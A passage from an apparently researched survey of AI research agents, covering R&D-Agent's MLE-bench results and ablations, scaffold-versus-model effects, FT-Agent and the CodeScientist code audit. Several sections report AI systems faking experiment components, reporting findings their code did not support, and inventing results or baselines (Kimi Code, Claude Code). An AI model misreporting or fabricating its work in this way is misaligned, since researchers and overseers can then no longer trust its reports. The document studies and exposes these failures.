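Q is the average reward the branch has earned, N(n) is the number of visits to the program, and N(n,a) is how many of those visits took this branch. The constant c, here 1, sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the search has visited a program nine times. Eight visits took a branch with an average reward of 0.74, so the branch's value is 0.74 + 3/9 = 1.07. The other visit took a branch with a reward of 0.72, so that branch's value is 0.72 + 3/2 = 2.22. The search therefore tries the second branch next, although its reward is slightly lower.

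An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones. FunSearch did much the same, using its two best-scoring examples at a time.

R&D-Agent mixes these methods. It runs several branches in parallel and starts each one from a different idea, because later programs inherit so much from the first. Within each branch, it searches greedily. Near the end, it merges branches, for example by combining the input features from one with the model from another. A merged program has several parents, so the record is a graph instead of a tree.

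### The other five components

Planning changes what the agent may try over time. In the first hour or so, it discourages slow techniques such as ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, and cross-validation, which trains a model repeatedly on different portions of the data. By about the fourth hour, it allows them. The plan also emphasizes novelty early on and refinement later.

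In R&D-Agent's reasoning step, the agent first identifies the biggest weakness of the current program, then forms a hypothesis about what would fix it, and then writes an idea specific enough to code. For data recorded over time, the weakness might be that the program ignores the order of events, and the hypothesis might be that a network with a memory for sequences would capture that order. The agent writes several ideas this way, and a language model picks one before any code runs. NovelSeek also ranks untested ideas, but R&D-Agent gets a new result about every 16 minutes on average, so it loses less time on a poor choice.

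Memory lets the branches learn from each other without becoming copies. When branch idea i is ready, the system adds the best idea from any branch and a random sample of other past ideas. It draws idea j with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{U_{ik}}}, \qquad U_{ij} = \alpha\, S_{ij}\, e^{-\gamma L} + \beta \tanh(\Delta_{ij})$$

S is the similarity in meaning between the two ideas, Δ is the difference in score, signed so that better results count for more, L is the length of the path so far, and α, β and γ are constants. As L grows, the first term shrinks, so the choice depends less on similarity and more on scores. U always lies between −2 and 2, so the most likely idea is at most about 55 times as likely as the least likely one, and weak ideas still have some chance. A language model then chooses an idea from this pool, modifies one, or writes a new one. If its branch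 is behind the best score, it is instructed to favour ideas from outside that branch.

The coding workflow saves time by debugging on a small sample of the training data. The agent writes the program, runs it on the sample, and corrects it until it works and makes sense before running it on the full dataset. The agent can then find a typing mistake in the first few minutes instead of after an hour of training.

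The last component is evaluation. The agent writes separate scoring code for each program, so two branches may measure accuracy on different data or in different ways, which makes their scores not comparable. R&D-Agent fixes the data split at the start. Before submitting, it collects the top programs from the branches and re-scores them all with one measure on one validation set. This makes the comparison fair, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores still favours programs that scored well by chance.

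### The results of October 2025

R&D-Agent won medals in 35.1% of the competitions when it used GPT-5 and ran for up to 12 hours on a single V100, an older data-centre graphics chip. The 35.1% is the average of three runs, which earned 27, 26 and 26 medals. The rate was 68.2% on the easy competitions, 21.1% on the medium ones and 22.2% on the hard ones. The language models cost about $21 per competition, and two-thirds of that went to development.

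| Agent | Model | GPU | Time limit | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | A10 | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| ML-Master, published result | DeepSeek-R1 | A100 | 12 hours | 29.3% |
| ML-Master, re-run by Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | V100 | 12 hours | 16.9% |
| ML-Master, re-run by Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 | V100 | 12 hours | 24.0% |
| R&D-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | V100 | 12 hours | 29.7% |
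| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | V100 | 12 hours | 35.1% |

Yang and colleagues ran ML-Master with the same model, hardware and time as their own system, R&D-Agent, and ML-Master scored 16.9%, 18 points lower. They concluded that R&D-Agent's design, and not just the choice of model, was responsible for the gap. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the ML-Master run a few months later, again with GPT-5 on a V100 for 12 hours, it scored 24.0%. Technical failures may explain part of the difference, since only 85% of ML-Master's entries were valid in the first run, compared with 98% in the second. The higher score reduces the gap to R&D-Agent to 11 points, which is still large. But even with the same model, running a rival's software in an unfamiliar environment evidently adds several points of uncertainty.

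Hardware and setup also affect the score. ML-Master scored 22.7% on the V100 with DeepSeek-R1, the same model used for its published score of 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the slower chip, differences in the software environment, chance, and their ban on looking up outside knowledge.

The May 2025 version has a cleaner comparison of scaffolds. R&D-Agent and AIDE both used o1-preview and had 24 hours. R&D-Agent reached 22.4%, compared with 16.9% for AIDE, even though R&D-Agent had a third as many processor cores and half the memory.

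### What each component contributed

To find out which components matter, Yang and colleagues replaced them one at a time with simpler substitutes. Zhang and colleagues later did the same for three of the components in an agent they call Gome. Gome's code is in R&D-Agent's repository, and its average scores and cost with GPT-5 are the same as R&D-Agent's, so the two papers very probably describe the same set of runs under two names.

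| Component removed | Experiments per competition | Share that improved the score | Medals out of 75 | Any-medal rate | Any-medal rate in Gome (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs) | 46 | 41% | 26.3 | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Planning | 48 | 39% | 20 | 26.7% | – |
| Branching search | 19 | 40% | 19 | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 55 | 23% | 20 | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Shared memory | 44 | 41% | 24 | 32.0% | 28.9% |

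Two more ablations concern development, and their baseline is a single full run that won 26 medals (34.7%). Without debugging on a sample, the system won 18 medals (24.0%) and was behind from the start. Without the common evaluation, it won 23 (30.7%), keeping pace with the full run for two hours and then falling behind as its programs became more complicated. Yang and colleagues also calculated that the system would have won 28 medals (37.3%) if it had always submitted whichever of its programs did best on the test data, so it lost only two medals by picking the wrong program. In most of the competitions where it won no medal, it had never written a program good enough to win one.

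These figures are imprecise because each ablation was run only once, which Yang and colleagues attribute to limited computing power. A pass over all 75 competitions takes up to 900 hours of GPU time and about $1,560 in model fees. In the three full runs with GPT-5, the system won a medal every time in 21 competitions, never in 43, and sometimes in the other 11. A single run could easily gain or lose a medal or two by chance in those 11, which is about the whole effect of removing shared memory. The losses of six or seven medals are harder to attribute to chance, but their order could easily be due to chance, since branching search ranks as the most valuable research component by a single medal.

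For the four research components, the team also ran only 40 of the 75 competitions, those where R&D-Agent, AIDE or ML-Master had won a medal, and counted the other 35 as losses. A weakened version therefore got no credit for any medal it might have won in those 35, which biases the comparison towards the full system. The effect is probably small, since none of the three agents had won a medal in any of the 35.

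The two sets of ablations differ most on branching. Removing it lowered the result by ten points in the single run and by fewer than three in the average of three runs. In the single run, the version without branches completed fewer than half as many experiments, because it no longer ran them in parallel, but almost the same share of them improved the score. It may have won fewer medals because it ran fewer experiments, and not because a chain of experiments without branches is a bad way to search.

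The evidence is strongest for multi-step reasoning. Both papers find that removing it lowers the score by eight or nine points. The other columns show that the system then ran more experiments but fewer of them helped, which may explain the drop. Removing planning barely changed the share of experiments that brought improvements, but the system won fewer medals. It won its first medal after 1.7 hours on average instead of 2.9, which Yang and colleagues interpret as rushing into a dead end. Another possible explanation is that this version won only the easy medals, which come early.

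The six losses total about 44 points, more than the system's entire score, so the components must depend on each other and their contributions can't simply be added.

When Yang and colleagues gave the system a library of notebooks and forum discussions from 85 other Kaggle competitions, its any-medal rate fell from 35.1% to 32.0%. On the easy competitions, the rate fell from 68.2% to 54.6%. It rose only on the hard ones, from 22.2% to 26.7%, a gain of about two medals over three runs. The team suspects that GPT-5 had already learned the standard techniques and that the extra material distracted it.

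### Better moves or a better route

A search has a policy, which selects the program to work on next, and a set of *operators*, which change one program into another, for example by repairing a bug or improving a working model. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately, testing greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary policies with different sets of operators on MLE-bench Lite. The best combination raised the rate of winning any medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

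Better search policies account for only part of the improvement. With AIDE's operators, the more advanced policies brought only marginal benefits, which *ScienceFlow* (2026) summarises as evidence that the operators are a key bottleneck. If every available step is weak, choosing between them more carefully makes little difference. In R&D-Agent, the operators are the reasoning and coding steps, which are among the components whose removal reduced performance most. The three-run ablation, in which reasoning mattered much more than branches, fits the AIDE result better than the original ablation does.

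How much exploration helps also depends on the problem. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, keeping the search strategy separate from the software that runs the experiments. A simple greedy hill-climbing agent almost matched the best tree-search agent, and both did much better than the rest. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that started greedy and explored more widely when progress stalled beat all six.

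R&D-Agent requires its branches to start from different points, but the evidence on whether variety helps is mixed. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), used eight tasks and found that agents with more varied experiments improved more. The 2026 study used more than twice as many tasks and found no significant link between the diversity of solutions and final performance. Agents that settled early and explored in a focused direction tended to do better. The larger study deserves more weight, but both report correlations, and neither shows how R&D-Agent would perform if its branches started from the same point.

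### Do scaffolds still matter as models improve?

Zhang and colleagues argue that tree search suits weak models but makes poor use of strong ones. Tree search reduces each experiment to a number and uses it to choose which branches to continue. It makes little use of error messages, training curves and logs, although these often show why a program did badly. Their system, Gome, has the model read this material, diagnose the problem and propose a specific change. The researchers compare this to following a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest, instead of trying points and keeping the highest. They acknowledge that this is only an analogy and that the search is not guaranteed to converge. The method also depends on correct diagnoses, and a weak model will often give wrong ones with confidence.

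To test the argument, they built a version of Gome that uses Monte Carlo tree search in place of the diagnosis and shared memory, and ran both versions, along with ML-Master, on ten models. These are six of the ten:

| Model | Gome | Gome with tree search | ML-Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
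| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.0% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% | 24.0% |

Tree search leads with the weakest models, the three methods are level with mid-strength models, and Gome leads with the strongest. Tree search's lead is only one or two medals (1.3 points each) over two or three runs, so the claim that it is better for weak models is shaky. Gome's lead of five to eight medals with GPT-5 is much more convincing, and it seems to come from the diagnosis step. Without that step, Gome scored 25.8%, slightly below the tree-search version.

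The tree search may have been a weak baseline, however. Its reward is the hyperbolic tangent of a program's raw score, which shrinks the differences between good programs. An accuracy of 95% gives a reward of 0.74 and an accuracy of 90% gives 0.72, as in the worked example above. The exploration bonus easily outweighs this difference in the few dozen experiments that fit into 12 hours, so the search would divide its time almost evenly between good and mediocre branches. For measures where lower is better, errors of 5 and 50 both give a reward of almost exactly −1, the same as a rejected program. ML-Master, which has its own reward, is a useful second comparison, but it ran with default settings, while Gome's developers had designed their system around the newer models.

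The table also allows a rough comparison of the effects of models and scaffolds. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 added 23 points in Gome, 14 in its tree-search version and 11 in ML-Master. Changing the scaffold moved the score by at most two points with GPT-4o and by up to 11 with GPT-5. The model therefore usually mattered more, but better models did not make the scaffolds interchangeable. ML-Master gained almost nothing when DeepSeek-R1 was replaced with o3 or GPT-5.

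*MARS* (2026), which introduces a modular agent with "reflective search", found the same stagnation when it re-ran AIDE on hard MLE-bench competitions with two generations of Google's Gemini. AIDE's any-medal rate was 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference of one medal across three runs. Another agent, Leeroo, reached 40.0% with Gemini 3 Pro, but it can also look up information from outside the competition.

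A scaffold can also combine models. In an experiment, R&D-Agent scored 18.6% with GPT-4.1 alone and 25.3% with o3 alone. It scored 29.3% when o3 proposed ideas and GPT-4.1 wrote the code.

Most rounds of the search fail even with a strong model. Zhang and colleagues examined 90 rounds in which Gome, using GPT-5, tried to predict how quickly RNA molecules break down. Thirty-one rounds produced a successful update. In 35 the diagnosis was plausible but wrong, in 21 the program needed too much memory or time, and in three the validation score improved while the test score got worse. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to reduce the wrong diagnoses. A better model might also learn to write programs that fit in the V100 GPU's memory.

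Returns also diminish quickly within a run. Gome entered a live Kaggle competition to forecast sales in Ecuadorian shops and finished in the top 15%. Its validation error fell from 0.485 to 0.327 in the first seven rounds, then only to 0.318 in the remaining 41. The adaptive agent in *FML-bench* treats a stall like this as a signal to search elsewhere.

### From competitions to training language models

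The Microsoft group has since tried a harder kind of task. In *FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular field. The agents have to find, clean and sometimes write the training examples themselves, whereas Kaggle supplies a ready dataset. The 13 tasks range from mathematics to patent examination, and each has a 12-hour limit.

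Their system, FT-Agent, follows a loop like R&D-Agent's. It plans the data and training together, runs a quick test of the plan, trains the model, and studies the model's errors before the next round. Li and colleagues compared it with OpenHands, the general coding platform that NovelSeek uses for larger projects, after giving OpenHands the same training tools. FT-Agent was the best of the methods they tried on 10 of the 13 tasks. It completed an average of 8.8 rounds per task, compared with 3.7 for OpenHands, and 24% of its rounds brought an improvement, compared with 17%. On a fact-checking task, it finished seven rounds in ten hours, while OpenHands spent 410 steps on its first round and ran out of time. Quick tests before full training seem to matter here for the same reason that debugging on a sample did on Kaggle.

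Some of FT-Agent's wins are small. It solved only two of 15 competition mathematics problems (13.3%), though Li and colleagues call this the most striking result because everything else scored zero. In drawing charts from tables, FT-Agent got nine of 25 answers right and OpenHands got six. OpenHands won clearly on predicting chemical reactions, with 60% accuracy against FT-Agent's 38%. The version of *FT-Dojo* published at ICML 2026 adds repeated runs and comparisons with other frontier agents, which support the main findings.

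The choice of planning model still affected accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the much older GPT-4o for planning only, accuracy fell by about 15 points on a patent task and 16 on the chart task.

FT-Agent used feedback unevenly, as two of its closed-loop runs show. In a molecule-editing task, its first attempt corrupted the model's vocabulary, and accuracy fell to 2%. The agent found the causes of its failures and eventually reached 56% by correcting the data format, adding software to filter out impossible molecules, and training for longer. In a patent task, it tried one popular training technique after another without finding out what was wrong. Accuracy dropped to 8% at one point, and the agent had made no gain after seven rounds.

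### Where MLE-bench stands now

The 35.1% that led the open-source systems in October 2025 has since been surpassed. Given more time, R&D-Agent itself reached 40.4% with the same model, in a 24-hour run under the name Gome. By March 2026, Zhang and colleagues were listing the agent Thesis, which used GPT-5-Codex and a much faster chip, at 48.4%.

Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists Disarray as the top agent, with a score of 77.8%. Disarray combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. It won medals in 90.9% of the 22 easy competitions, compared with 68.2% for R&D-Agent. The gap is larger on the 53 medium and hard competitions, where the rates work out to about 72% and 21%. Disarray differs from R&D-Agent in both its models and its scaffold, so its score can't be used to tell how much each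 contributed.

A result from May 2026 suggests that the scaffold contributes a nontrivial share of performance. Orze (2026), an open-source framework with several specialised roles, also won 20 of the 22 easy medals, using Claude Opus 4 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. R&D-Agent had won 15 with GPT-5, which came out a few months after Claude Opus 4. Orze had twice the time and an H100, a far faster chip than the V100, so the scaffold cannot account for the whole difference. The result also comes from a single run, while OpenAI's *MLE-bench* guidelines recommend at least three.

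With 20 of 22 medals won, the easy subset can no longer separate the best agents. The competitions are also old, and their winning methods have been public for years, so a model may have read about a solution during training. Such contamination, which OpenAI examined when it built the benchmark, limits what a medal can show about research ability, because a model can do well on Kaggle by recognising a familiar problem and reusing what worked before, which is a poor way to discover anything new.

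## How an idea becomes code, and what a code audit finds

R&D-Agent can rank its programs because every entry to a Kaggle competition gets a score on the same data. CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, has no such score because each of its experiments is designed to answer a different question, such as whether a language model can identify its wrong predictions. Someone therefore has to read the results to find out if they are true. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran the system on 50 ideas and checked the results unusually thoroughly. Outside researchers reviewed the write-ups, and then one of the paper's authors read the code and re-ran the experiments.

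The system ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of its experiments studied GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Newer models have long since surpassed both. Jansen and colleagues released the paper in March 2025 and published it in a peer-reviewed conference collection that July.

### From two papers to a plan

CodeScientist needs a set of research papers and a library of *codeblocks*, which are short, vetted programs for common tasks. For the main test, the team supplied 57 recent papers about agents and the simulated worlds where researchers test them. The ten codeblocks covered tasks such as calling a language model, plotting results and comparing two methods statistically. One showed how to build a ReAct agent, a common design in which a language model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action.

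To generate ideas, CodeScientist picks two papers at random and puts them in a prompt with summaries of the codeblocks. The prompt lists ways to form a new idea, such as combining the papers, extending one of them or challenging an assumption. The team calls this a genetic search because combining papers resembles crossover and altering an idea resembles mutation. The comparison is loose, because CodeScientist draws its ideas only from papers and codeblocks, while FunSearch also draws on its best earlier attempts. CodeScientist's results affect how it rewrites a program, but not which hypothesis it tests next.

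The codeblock summaries keep the ideas feasible. In early trials, nearly all the ideas were too complex or open-ended for the system to build, and some required it to download and modify any model a paper mentioned. Claude now has to specify a hypothesis, the variables, a measure, baselines and a small pilot. It also lists every piece of code the experiment would need and notes whether each one already exists.

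A domain expert chooses which ideas to pursue and can add two or three sentences of advice. The most common advice in the published comments was to measure partial progress in a game instead of completion. Agents rarely finish these games, so two methods compared on completion would often both score zero.

A planning step then turns the idea and the comments into detailed instructions for an experiment at three scales. The plan for an experiment on confidence had a trial of 3 games with 10 moves each, a pilot of 20 games with 25 moves each, and a full experiment of 200 games with 50 moves each. The system debugs its program on the trial before running the pilot. The paper's main text describes the move from the pilot to the full experiment as automatic, but the published planning prompt includes an instruction to stop after the pilot until a person approves the full run. Five of the six discoveries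 that passed all the checks are based on pilots.

### Generate, run, reflect

Claude writes a Python program based on the plan and the relevant codeblocks. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its output and errors. If the program calls a commercial language model, the call passes through software that tracks the cost and enforces a limit. Claude then reads the code and the logs and decides whether the experiment has finished and followed the plan. If not, it rewrites the program and the cycle repeats.

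| | Limit per experiment | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging rounds | 25 | 15.8 |
| Cost | $10 | $4.23 |
| Time | 6 hours | 131 minutes |

The average program was 506 lines long. The debugging prompt includes a warning that Claude tends to write fake versions of parts of an experiment it doesn't know how to build, which the developers had evidently seen happen. But Claude also wrote the program and decides whether it is faithful to the plan.

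When an experiment finishes, CodeScientist writes a short paper and a summary. The summary classifies the result as supporting the hypothesis, rejecting it or inconclusive, and flags anything that might interest a researcher. Because the same plan can lead to quite different programs, the system builds each experiment five times and compares the results. It calls them consistent if at least four of the five runs reach the same conclusion, limited if two or fewer finish, and mixed otherwise.

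People are involved at five points:

- choosing the papers
- writing the codeblocks, or correcting ones that a language model drafted
- selecting the ideas
- commenting on them
- checking the results

The team describes the system as semi-automated for this reason.

### From 2,000 ideas to six discoveries

| Stage | Number remaining | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | about 2,000 | Claude, using 200 combinations of papers |
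| Ideas selected | 50 | A domain expert |
| Experiments attempted | 250 | Five for each idea |
| Experiments completed | 41% (about 100) | Claude |
| Candidate discoveries | 19 | Claude, if at least one of the five runs looked interesting |
| Passed outside review | 13 | Three researchers, who read only the papers |
| Passed code review and re-running | 6 | One of the authors |

The 250 runs cost about $1,060, or about $176 per surviving discovery, without counting anyone's time. The success rate of 6 in 50 applies to hand-picked ideas. The expert stopped after finding 50 that looked workable and sufficiently different, so nobody knows how many of the 2,000 would have led to a discovery.

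Of the 250 runs, 32% used up their 25 debugging rounds and 18% ran out of time, mostly because of bugs that Claude never fixed. In another 9%, the program was longer than the roughly 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) that Claude could write at a time. No run hit the $10 limit, so a larger budget alone would not have prevented the failures, although more debugging rounds or a model with longer output might have prevented some.

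Long experiments are hard to complete because every step has to work. AstaBench, a later set of tests from the Allen Institute, includes research tasks that typically need 10 to 15 steps. According to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), agents completed up to about 70% of the individual steps, but their chance of completing a whole task was near zero. If each step succeeded independently 70% of the time, an agent would get through ten steps in 3% of attempts and fifteen in 0.5%.

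The completed runs then went through a lenient filter. An idea became a candidate if at least one of its five runs looked promising, and Claude was prompted to flag differences that were only "trending towards significance". With about 100 completed runs, a 5% significance threshold would produce about five positive results by chance even if every hypothesis were false, so some of the 19 candidates were probably flukes.

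### What reviewers missed by reading only the papers

The three outside reviewers worked in natural language processing and had published on agents and virtual environments. They rated each paper's soundness and novelty, and a paper passed if most of them thought it met a minimum standard on both. The standard was low, since a study with minor methodological concerns still counted as sound and a minor variation on existing work counted as novel. The description of the "likely sound" grade began with the words "Assuming faithful execution".

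Reviewers of human papers usually make the same assumption. Jansen and colleagues point out that conferences often don't require reviewers to check code, partly because they trust authors to be competent and to act in good faith. That trust is misplaced when a language model wrote the program. Automated reviewers that see only the text can't check the code either, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that they could not detect a paper whose ablations were all invented.

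The outside reviewers rejected six of the 19 candidates, all for lack of soundness. The author who checked the code and re-ran the experiments rejected seven more. The paper's text accounts for only 12 of these 13 rejections and a caption gives 11, so the counts below come from the paper's comments on the individual candidates.

| Main problem | Rejected by outside reviewers | Rejected only by the author |
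|---|---|---|
| Baseline, benchmark or method too simple | 3 | 3 |
| Effect disappeared with more samples | 0 | 3 |
| Major error in the code | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear purpose | 1 | 0 |
| Too little detail to judge | 1 | 0 |

Eight candidates met the standard for both soundness and novelty according to all three outside reviewers, but the author rejected four of them. The author also rejected three of the five candidates that passed with some disagreement among the reviewers.

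Not all seven of the author's rejections required access to the code. One agent had only beaten a baseline that acted at random, which is clear from the paper's main claim. The outside reviewers had rejected three other candidates for the same weakness but let this one through. The clearest evidence for checking code and re-running experiments therefore comes from four cases, one in which the experiment did not do what its paper described and three in which the results did not last. One person, who had helped create the system, made the final decisions, so a different expert might have judged some candidates differently.

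### A graph that the agent never used

In one rejected experiment, an agent played a text game and built a graph of what it learned. Each link in the graph was a simple fact, such as that a cookbook is in the kitchen. A language model extracted the facts from the game's text, and a further step verified them. CodeScientist reported that the agent performed better with this verification step than without it, which would suggest that more accurate knowledge had led to better moves. All three outside reviewers rated the work novel, and two rated it sound.

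The author who read the code found that both agents built a graph but never used it, and instead chose their actions at random. The reported advantage was therefore a difference between two random players, and the verification step could not have caused it.

Jansen and colleagues say that such errors are hard to find because the code usually contains much of what the write-up describes in some form. The mistake may be in a single line of a long program. In this case, the agent did build a graph, and the secondary finding that the verification step confirmed only about 80% of the extracted facts held up. But the graph was not connected to the choice of action. A control experiment could have revealed this by giving the agent an empty or scrambled graph and checking whether its score changed.

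### An advantage that vanished

In another experiment, a ReAct agent was given an explicit map of how the locations in a game connect. An expert commenting on the idea wrote that "you'd expect this to work". CodeScientist reported that the agent beat an ordinary ReAct agent, and all three outside reviewers considered the study sound and novel. When the author re-ran it with more samples, the advantage disappeared. The same happened with an agent that had a planning step and with one that remembered which recent actions had raised its score.

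Small samples make such results easy to produce. Suppose that two agents are equally good, and that their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, vary between games with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each agent plays n separate games, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{n}+\frac{0.2^2}{n}} = 0.2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 10 games each, one agent will lead by at least 0.09 in about a third of experiments. With 50 games each, that figure falls to 0.04. CodeScientist's pilots were often the smaller size, and each idea had five chances to produce a promising result. Small experiments also miss real effects, and Jansen and colleagues expect theirs could detect only the largest.

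The re-runs appear to have used CodeScientist's own programs with larger samples. Comments in the published code record the changes, for example "Changed from 5 to 50 games". Re-running a program with a larger sample is a good way to find out whether a result was luck, but it can't reveal a mistake in the program, because the same mistake will affect every run.

### What survived

One of the six surviving discoveries is that GPT-4o-mini's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The model had to predict what a cooking game would display after each move and rate its confidence in each change. Over 642 predictions in 50 games, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers already knew that language models judge their own confidence poorly and struggle to simulate such games, but the combination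 of the two is new.

The measurement was also rough. GPT-4o-mini graded its own predictions, and the program counted a change only if the model happened to use the same name for it when predicting and grading. Grading errors could therefore explain some of the weak correlation.

Another discovery concerns choosing resistors, electronic components sold in standard values. GPT-4o-mini had to combine up to three to get as close as possible to a target resistance. It came within 1% of the target in 24% of attempts. A simple program that chose the best single resistor or pair did so in 94%, and one that tried every combination did so in 100%. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it is unsurprising that a program built for arithmetic beats a small language model at it. The 150 attempts also covered only 50 different targets.

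Jansen and colleagues describe the discoveries as incremental. They have no evidence on whether more runs would produce something more important or whether this way of generating ideas can't.

Some findings passed the audit despite weaknesses. For instance, CodeScientist reported that 96.7% of the text games GPT-4o-mini wrote in two stages had all the required features, compared with 66.7% of those it wrote in one. To check for a way to win, the program searched each game's code for words such as "win" or "victory", so a game that was impossible to win could still pass.

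The most serious case is an agent for DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world in which agents carry out scientific investigations. CodeScientist reported that a ReAct agent with a graph-based memory scored 0.29 for progress over 50 attempts, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary ReAct agent. Neither agent ever completed the task. The author who audited the code judged that the result "appears true".

However, the program in the paper's appendix has much the same fault as the rejected graph experiment. The graph agent writes facts into its graph but never reads the graph when choosing an action. Neither agent calls a language model, so neither is really a ReAct agent. The graph agent also has better rules for exploring. It avoids places it has already visited and heads towards animals it hasn't measured, which is a more likely reason for its higher score. Unless the author examined a different version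 of the program, the audit missed the problem.

Jansen and colleagues call the six results "candidate discoveries" even after the audit, because they may have overlooked mechanisms that the system misreported. In this example, re-running the experiment on 50 attempts would confirm that the scores differ but would not show that the explanation is wrong.

### Taking people out

In a pilot with no human input, CodeScientist generated and ran 100 ideas, and two of the results (2%) passed an internal review. The success rate for the 50 ideas in the main test was 12%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02 in an exact test). But an expert had selected and commented on the ideas in the main test, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the selection from that of the comments. The two results from the pilot also didn't have to pass an outside review.

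In a second test, the team re-ran the 50 selected ideas without the expert's comments, and four of the six discoveries appeared again. The other two may have depended on the comments, or the system may have written worse programs this time. To tell which, the team would have had to repeat the original test with the comments and count how many of the six discoveries reappeared.

Jansen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from either test, because results vary widely between runs, discoveries are rare, and a test large enough to be reliable would cost too much. They report that an early, fully automated version duplicated ideas more often, failed more often during debugging and produced less convincing results.

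### Newer models and wider audits

The lead developer has since run CodeScientist with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *CodeDistiller*, Jansen, Hassan and Narasimha (2025) gave it 60 materials science problems. They compared a version with general codeblocks to one that also had an example distilled automatically from a relevant code repository. Each version got two tries per problem, with up to 15 debugging rounds and $5 per try. Both versions produced a solution for 50 of the 60 problems.

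If the two tries were independent, this would imply a completion rate of at least 59% per run, compared with 41% in the original test. The newer runs also had tighter limits on cost and debugging. But the improvement can't all be credited to the model, because a materials scientist had restricted the problems to ones that needed little outside data.

The newer model could still complete an experiment without doing what the task required. One problem called for predictions based on Tox21, a dataset of chemical toxicity. The version with only general codeblocks made up its data by copying 20 hand-picked molecules, while the version with the extra example used the real dataset of 6,258 compounds. Better codeblocks can therefore make an experiment more faithful to the task as well as more likely to run.

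*CodeDistiller* also compares the models' own judgements of success with an expert's. Three models each tried to turn code repositories into working examples, and the expert checked 50 repositories for which all three had reported success. The published percentages imply that 49 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's examples worked correctly, 43 of GPT-5's and 21 of those from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. If newer models judge their own work this much more accurately, fewer broken experiments will count as complete. But these examples were demonstrations of existing software, which are easier to judge than new scientific claims.

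The Allen Institute has also moved on to other systems. One of them, AutoDiscovery, helps researchers find questions worth asking about their data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ai2 introduces AutoDiscovery, an automated scientific discovery AI system* (2026).

Mismatches between papers and experiments also occur in other systems, at very different rates. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports them for 77% of papers from Moonshot's Kimi Code, 31% from Anthropic's Claude Code and 5% from OpenAI's Codex. The mismatches include results that differ from the logs and components that the paper describes but the code lacks. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines that it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when experiments failed. The low rate for Codex suggests that such mismatches are avoidable, although a paper can match its code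 and logs and still report a weak experiment.

Reading hundreds of lines of code for every claim is slow, so researchers are trying to automate the audit. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, present ReAgent, a system that extracts a paper's claims, looks for the code behind each one, and then runs the relevant experiments. ReAgent both reads and runs the code because reading can't establish that the code produced the reported numbers, and running it can reproduce those numbers even if the method differs from the one in the paper, as in the DiscoveryWorld experiment.

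Missing materials can also prevent an audit. Shen and colleagues could audit only 96 of 188 repositories from an automated research system called AutoSOTA. Of the other 92, three lacked a report, ten lacked the code, and 79 depended on unavailable datasets or trained models.

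## What decides whether a result counts

In the CodeScientist audit, a person had to read the code and repeat the experiments. A loop that runs dozens of experiments a day needs an automated check, and the available ones differ greatly in what they can catch.

### A ranking of verifiers

Ding and colleagues sort the checks used in automated research into eight tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. The table below follows the same general order, ranking six verifiers by how hard it is for a false result to get past them.

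| Verifier | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Executable test | Wrong output on the cases it runs | Errors in other cases, and code written only to pass the test |
| Physical measurement | A prediction that nature contradicts | A misread instrument, or a wrong explanation of a real effect |
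| Held-out data | A gain that came from luck or memorisation | Flaws that all the data share, and leaks between the sets |
| Human judgment | Weak baselines, unclear aims, implausible explanations | Errors buried in code, and flukes |
| A model's opinion | Contradictions and gaps in the text, at little cost | Anything the text hides, and mistakes the model would make itself |

Stronger verifiers tend to apply to fewer kinds of claims. A proof checker can only handle claims that someone has written as formal mathematics, while a model can generate an assessment of any claim. Developers often use a weak verifier because no stronger one applies.

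The table's ranking of verifiers also assumes that people use them properly. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. Self-grading is at the bottom of the table. In the developers' tests of the chemistry agent ChemCrow, GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Newer models are better judges, but a model that makes a mistake while writing may well repeat it while grading.

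### What a proof certificate leaves open

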